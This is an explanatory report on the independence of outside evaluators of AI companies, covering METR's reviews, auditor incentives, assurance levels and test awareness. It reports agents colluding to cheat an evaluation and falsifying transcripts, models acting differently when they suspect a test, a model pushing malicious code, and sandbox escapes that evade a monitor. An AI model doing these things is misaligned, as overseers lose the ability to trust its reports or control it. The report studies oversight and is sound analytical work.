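Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seemed more interested in learning how OpenAI would score the test than in stealing the answers. The test had encouraged this because, by its creators' estimate, 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

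#### How far to trust the findings

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

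The evidence had weaknesses too. The agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. The investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems themselves. However, they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public one. The investigators also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced some of their decisions but not their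 conclusions.

#### What it added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI had already presented its findings at a security conference in August and published its technical report the same day the investigators published theirs. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the investigators with new details about how the agents communicated. The investigators also described the agents' motives and the gaps in the evidence at length, which matters because a company has little incentive to explain why its own account might be wrong.

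But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's report also drew partly on their work, so where the two reports agree, they are not two separate confirmations.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent its longest stay at a company studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

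The access showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording wasn't false, but the difference matters because Anthropic's own threshold is a sustained doubling.

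METR's estimate of a rough doubling applied only to well-specified tasks, and its team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from fully checking that guess. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

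Anthropic also influenced what METR could study, since it could decline individual requests. Midway through the review, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division. METR disclosed both this change and the fact that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work.

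### Have access and editorial freedom grown?

| | What METR received | What it took on trust or couldn't establish | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot sabotage review**, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Computing estimates; most checklist answers | Review it under a nondisclosure agreement |
| **Frontier Risk Report**, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Much of what the companies said about their own practices | Redact non-public information, or leave the project silently |
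| **GPT-5.6 Sol**, June 2026 | Final and less restricted versions, raw chain of thought, written answers | A robust measure of the model's ability | Block conclusions based on non-public information |
| **Hugging Face investigation**, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Causes in training; OpenAI's safeguards and remedies | Redact non-public information |
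| **Claude Opus 5.5**, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model | Compliance with Anthropic's thresholds (not attempted) | Edit the summary, subject to METR's final approval |
| **Misalignment review**, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Everything the report took as given | Veto or redact it |
| **Study of research speed**, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | How Anthropic divides its computing power; AI's exact contribution | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |

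Outside reviewers' access has clearly grown, though unevenly. In 2025 METR mostly read documents and sent questions, and by the autumn of 2026 it was working inside companies for weeks. But the misalignment review of October 2026 involved less evidence than the pilot a year earlier.

Editorial freedom has grown less steadily. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In May 2026 it published a report that no company had the right to approve, but the next month it needed OpenAI's approval again. The terms seem to depend more on the type of work and the company than on the date. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work with Anthropic, following the company's announcement about independent evaluators.

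The most useful change is METR's right to disclose that a company has redacted something important. This right matters more as METR gets more access, because the best evidence is often what a company most wants to protect. In the 2025 pilot, METR saw a little more than the public did and could vouch for small redactions. In November 2026, it saw far more than the public, which had to take much more of METR's conclusion on trust.

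### If a company set out to mislead its reviewers

When METR published the pilot review, it said that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. For example, a company that wanted to mislead METR could have stood by its first answer to the question about training pressure.

Employees make such deception harder. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read the checklist answers so that they could object to any they knew were wrong. It also sought private interviews with employees who had not seen those answers, but completed only one before it published. Suppose that one in ten relevant employees knows about a hidden problem and would reveal it in a private conversation. Interviewing one employee at random would then have a 10% chance of exposing it, while interviewing 15 would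 have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Real interviews are less reliable than this, because volunteers aren't a random sample and a company may limit knowledge of a problem to a few people.

Reviewers can also attack a control themselves instead of asking whether it works. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A company can't easily dispute a weakness that an outsider has demonstrated, but METR still relies on the company's account of what it does next. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

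A model could also mislead reviewers at an honest company. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot settle whether it had, because METR would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

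## What makes an evaluator independent?

METR depends on AI companies for access and often for permission to publish, but not for money. Other outside evaluators are also independent in only some respects, so it helps to look at each form of company influence separately.

### Six questions

1. Who selects the evaluator? A company that can choose among evaluators can choose a lenient one. It never has to ask for leniency, because evaluators can see for themselves which of them get more work.
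2. Who pays? An evaluator that gets most of its income from one client can't easily afford to lose that client.
3. Who sets the scope and method? If a company rules out the most worrying question, even a scrupulous evaluator may write a reassuring report.
4. Who controls access and time? An evaluator with three days and the finished product will probably find less than one with a month and a version without safeguards.
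5. Who controls publication? A company that can block reports can let only the favourable ones through.
6. Who checks the evaluator? An evaluator can be free of company influence and still do careless work, and readers of its report often couldn't tell.

The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of evaluator, though individual contracts differ.

| | Paid contractor | Non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Rival company | Auditor under the 2026 Accord |
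|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects?** | The company | Usually the company, by invitation | The company, by agreeing to voluntary testing | The two companies choose each other | The company |
| **Who pays?** | The company | Donors, the company or both | Taxpayers | Unknown; presumably the tester | Presumably the company |
| **Who sets scope and method?** | Mostly the company | Both negotiate the scope; the evaluator usually chooses the methods | The institute, within its agreement with the company | The tester | The Accord sets the broad subject; the rest is unknown |
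| **Who controls access and time?** | The company | The company | Mostly the company | The company under test | Unknown |
| **Who controls publication?** | The company | Depends on the contract | Largely unknown | Each tester published its findings; any right of the other to edit them is unknown | The auditor reports to a board committee; the rest is unknown |
| **Who checks the evaluator?** | Unknown | Usually no outside body, though some follow a shared standard | Ministers and legislators | Unknown | Unknown |

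In the last column, "unknown" means that neither the Accord nor the December statement settles the matter, though a company's contract with its auditor may.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a whole system of evaluators can "appear formally independent" while working largely on developers' terms.

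An evaluator that is independent of the company can still have a stake in the results. A rival may gain customers from a damaging report, and a non-profit whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming one. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore not let evaluators' pay depend on how many failures they find.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on how these arrangements affect honesty comes from outside AI. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial plants.

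Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid the private firm that audited it. Auditors visited three times a year, for about a day each time, to measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and air emissions.

The system already had safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

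The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
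- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' own in both groups.

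#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke. Only 41% met it when the measurements were repeated. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the legal maximum, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

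Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

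#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the other group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit of 30. This is based on the standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment.

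The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained over the limit. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

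#### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the improvement might fade over time, for example if the staff who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

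The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI too, but the remedy would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a measurement with the same equipment to check whether the first was right. Some AI evaluations can be checked in a similar way, by rerunning a benchmark or testing whether a filter blocks a given set of requests. But no comparable measurement exists for whether a model has a hidden aim.

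Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study, while only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help someone develop biological weapons.

Spot checks deter less when each evaluator does only a few jobs. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, and each reading had a 20% chance of being remeasured, there would be a 96% chance that at least one false reading would be checked (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For an AI evaluator that falsified one result in each of three large projects a year, the chance at the same rate would be only 49% (1 − 0.8³). To match the 96% chance, an overseer of AI evaluators would need to recheck a much larger share of their work.

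Finally, plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. An honest report on an AI company may change little if it goes only to people who don't want to act on it.

### Lessons from financial audit and aviation

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company, so an unfavorable audit would have put both its auditing and consulting income at risk.

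Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects audit firms and can fine them. Listed companies and securities brokers have to fund the PCAOB, so they can't withhold money if they dislike its decisions.

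But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The reforms changed how auditors are checked much more than how they are selected and paid. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

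Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for credit ratings. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its mortgage-backed securities from one agency could go to another. Research that Duflo and colleagues cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies seemed to have more business at stake.

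The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but under a system it adopted in 2005, manufacturers could select and manage them. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees and protecting them from company interference.

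Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. A government inspector who relied on the same information might have been misled too. The case suggests that an AI company that controls an evaluator's access can undermine the evaluation even when someone else selects and pays the evaluator.

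### Safeguards for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections, most of which have precedents in these older fields:

- Auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships with AI companies.
- Standard terms of engagement should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, should have to wait for a cooling-off period.
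- The industry should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.
- A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, should be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to introduce and probably the weakest on its own. In Gujarat, everyone knew that plants paid their auditors, but this didn't make the audit reports more accurate. Standard terms could help more, because an evaluator could refuse a gag clause without losing the work to a competitor that accepts one.

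Some states have begun to oversee evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law of September 2026 lets a state agency designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require AI developers to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois will require audits from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies.

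#### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that under AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it.

SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, has explained how it applies the standard to its own work. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it got. It accepts money for some evaluations, but never on terms that depend on the result, and its public reports state whether it received any. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports.

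Companies see those reports in advance and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact. They have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also goes beyond the standard to protect its test. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the rest. If a company had trained its model on the shared tasks, the model would probably do worse on the private ones. SecureBio gives companies only summary scores so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

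These rules deal well with methods and publication, but the company still decides whom to invite and how much access to give. An evaluator that gets too little access can say so in its report but can't demand more. SecureBio is also describing its own conduct, so an outsider would still have to check whether it follows the rules.

#### Who should pay

An evaluator can avoid taking money from the companies it evaluates by relying on donations, as METR does. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large network of evaluators. They want AI companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that this would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. A non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An evaluator would have to stop working on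 a company after a set period.

The weak point of this plan is that companies would contribute voluntarily. A similar problem affects Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and can't withdraw the money. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board depends on Meta to refill the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory by law. Evaluators would submit a plan for each job, and the fund would choose among qualified bidders, with some rotation. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed each stage, whatever they found. It would also hold a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator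 could block.

This is close to the Gujarat system because an outside body would choose and pay the evaluator and recheck its work. That body would have a lot of power, so the people who run the fund would need protection from both the industry and politicians. The authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, which may give them an interest in expanding the field, but their proposal follows the experimental evidence more closely than a voluntary fund would.

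Even a compulsory fund might have little choice of evaluator. If only one organisation could test a model for a certain danger, that organisation would get the job every time, and the company would know in advance who would do the testing.

### What internal auditors can add

The Accord requires each company to have an internal audit team. Its members are employees who check other employees' work and report to the board of directors, so that the managers they criticise can't simply suppress the findings.

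Such a team has advantages over visiting evaluators. It is there all year, including the weeks when staff use a model that no outsider has seen. It can learn how the company's systems work, notice when a control stops working, and check a month later whether anyone has repaired it. The company can also share secrets with it with less fear of a leak. For example, an internal auditor could confirm that the company released the same version of a model that went through safety testing.

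The company selects and pays internal auditors, who may also own its shares or hope for promotion. Their reports can't give the public much confidence if only the board reads them. Internal auditors are more independent when the board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the head of their team and sets its budget. They also shouldn't design the controls they check, since they would then be assessing their own work.

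All of this depends on the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who oppose him can lose their seats. Even a board free of such pressure has duties to the company and its shareholders, whose interests may differ from the public's when a delay would be expensive.

Internal auditors are most useful to outsiders when they keep records of tests, failed controls and unresolved objections. An outside auditor can later examine those records and interview the team in private.

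Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, and that Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Embedded evaluators can learn almost as much as employees, but they may also come to see problems as employees do. A large consultancy may also have other business with AI companies, the kind of tie that Sarbanes-Oxley restricts for financial auditors.

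*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contracts that give embedded evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work. A company would then find it harder to restrict access after an evaluator noticed something worrying. Evaluators would also rotate, and the company would not have excessive control over their notes.

### Objections to greater independence

#### Outsiders know the systems less well

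A company's engineers know which prompts and tools get the best performance from a model, and an outsider may misread a log that an employee would understand. Companies can reduce outsiders' disadvantage by supplying documents, answering questions and correcting factual errors in drafts, without having a veto over the conclusions.

Frequent rotation would make the problem worse, because each new evaluator would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, an evaluator might stay with one company for two or three years while a different organisation repeats some of its tests.

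#### Skilled evaluators are few and often come from the companies

Few people are qualified to do these evaluations, and many of them are the companies' own staff or contractors. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends, career paths and ideas about which risks matter. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that evaluators may later want jobs at the companies they assess.

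*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that evaluation organisations aren't independent of AI companies at all. That claim is too sweeping, because an evaluator with no independence would probably not have published METR's critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But one critical review can't show how often evaluators soften their judgements, which they may do without noticing.

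Strict cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. A narrower rule would exclude fewer by letting somebody who left OpenAI last year evaluate Google's models but not OpenAI's, provided they had no remaining financial interest in the results. This wouldn't remove a shared way of thinking, so evaluation teams also need people from other backgrounds, such as biologists, security specialists and experienced auditors. Many checks of a company's records and procedures don't require machine learning expertise.

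#### Governments have interests of their own

A government institute doesn't need a company's money, but its priorities can change with the administration. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes direction from the secretary of commerce. NIST, its parent agency, says the centre's work with foreign institutes aims, among other things, to promote innovation and "reflect American values". An institute with that mission might hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass a leading American company.

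Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the centre isn't independent of industry either, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. The criticism is fair about access, but it doesn't show that companies have changed the centre's findings.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators could sit outside government, partly to protect it from political shifts and limits on public salaries. That offers only partial protection. The PCAOB, for example, is a non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and removed its chairman in 2021. Using several evaluators with different sponsors may be safer. If British and American institutes and a non-profit all tested the same model, one government would find it harder to hide a bad result.

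#### Distance can cost access

Researchers who probe models risk losing access to them, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), so some evaluators accept limits on what they can publish in return for more access. That can be reasonable, because a redacted report based on internal records may reveal more than a complete report based on a chatbot that anyone can use.

The bargain is necessary only because companies can refuse access without much consequence. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral arbitrator to make binding decisions in disputes over access. A company could propose another way to answer the evaluator's question, but the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. European law already has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms.

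They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid evaluation result. An evaluator who couldn't test a model properly would report that, and the company couldn't present the evaluation as a pass. Evaluators could adopt this rule without waiting for a new law, as long as their contracts let them publish the result.

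## How much assurance could independent evaluation give?

An evaluator can be completely independent and still be wrong. Suppose an outside fund chose and paid the evaluator, which used its own methods and could publish whatever it found. Its report would probably be honest, but it might rest on three weeks of access to one model and documents the company picked. The confidence the report deserves depends on what the evaluator saw and how much it had to take on trust.

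### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use this idea to sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. (These differ from Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, which describe only what a company gives an evaluator.) An auditor at level 1 or 2 can catch a company's mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. Auditors at levels 3 and 4 aim to catch deception as well. The cost estimates are very rough, and the views on feasibility date from January 2026.

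| | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can detect | Time and cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1: limited** | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Yes |
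| **Level 2: moderate** | Also a partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving it | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Months at least; $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| **Level 3: high** | Any system, record or employee, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
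| **Level 4: very high** | Also the hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Continuous; several million dollars a year | No; possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company runs a hacking test five times and reports only the run in which its model did worst. A level 1 auditor might discover the model's ability through its own tests, but it couldn't know about the other four runs. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads samples of its logs, so it has a fair chance of noticing the missing runs. A level 3 auditor can see every run on the systems it monitors. To fool a level 4 auditor, the company would also have to hide the runs from people inspecting its hardware.

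Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of the time at level 1, where an auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements and can say little about the company as a whole. One of their examples is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, for which METR had to take much of its evidence from Anthropic's written answers. In some other industries, work this limited wouldn't count as an audit.

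Practice has since moved closer to level 2. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can redact only narrow, predefined categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. But METR's study of research speed that autumn fell short of level 2 in one respect, because Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its computing power, and a level 2 auditor would have those records.

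### Correct findings that mislead

An auditor can correctly assess what it examined and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

An auditor may examine only the best-behaved of a developer's many systems, which include research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. In early July 2026, even a thorough audit of OpenAI's public models would have missed the internal research model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

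Settings can also change after the test. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot can't carry out a cyberattack, and in April the company lets it browse the web and run code. The finding no longer describes the product, even though the model is the same. A smaller change, such as a looser filter for one group of customers, could have a similar effect, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

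Parts of an AI system that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model might refuse to break into a network but agree to list the programs running on a server, explain a known flaw in one of them and write code to test for that flaw. System administrators need this kind of help every day. An agent that links these steps and repeats them on thousands of servers has carried out much of an attack. An auditor who tests only the model can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can keep a dangerous model fairly safe.

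A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but keep the model weights on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without any of the filters that the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Auditors can reduce these errors by examining the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of computing use are especially helpful because a large undisclosed training run should leave a gap in them.

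### What tests can't show

A test shows the least a model can do, not the most, whoever runs it. An independent evaluator has less reason to stop trying early, but may still lack the time, computing power or ideas to find everything the model can do. Someone may also find a better method soon after the evaluation ends, and the old result will then understate the model's abilities even though the model hasn't changed.

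Results also become outdated as companies update their products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Anthropic released versions of Mythos in June, September and November 2026, so an auditor who spent four months on the June version would have reported after the September version came out. Findings about how the company makes decisions would probably have stayed accurate for longer.

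They therefore propose three schedules. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automatic monitoring would cover settings that change from day to day. Each certificate would state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would become invalid if these changed materially.

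Deciding which changes to a product are material is difficult because the field has no agreed threshold. A certificate might lapse every week under a strict rule, while a loose rule could let it cover a product that the auditor never tested.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests of a model's tendencies are useful only if the model behaves in much the same way outside them, which is becoming harder to assume. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the latest findings from pre-release tests by AISI, the British institute. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

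A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic has a narrower measure, described by cheema, of whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the results. It found good evidence of such influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The score doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

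Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The work took a few days and covered a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

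In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model may therefore do badly because it has misunderstood the test, so an evaluator can't assume that every score overstates a model's safety.

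A clean result is still harder to interpret than a failed one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous tendency, and that a test exposes 80 of them when they behave as usual and raises no false alarms. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.2%. Now suppose that every model suspects a test 96% of the time, and that the dangerous ones always behave well when they do. The test then exposes only about three dangerous models (80 × 0.04), and 9.7% of the models that pass are dangerous (97/997), compared with 10% before testing. If suspicion changes the dangerous models' behaviour only half the time, the figure is about 6%.

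The worst case is probably too pessimistic for current models, but nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. An independent evaluator has the same problem as the company, because the model reacts to signs of a test regardless of who is paying for it. Outsiders can help by designing tests that look less familiar, but experts may still disagree about what a good result means. After the British institute's incident in July 2026, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the test.

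A failed test is stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

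If models can detect when they are being tested, evaluators could rely more on records of ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Auditors at level 3 would depend heavily on such monitoring.

However, monitoring is getting harder too. In one of the British institute's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated test environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected setup, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was tested with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

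*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected. If that continues, level 3 may become less reassuring before anyone achieves it.

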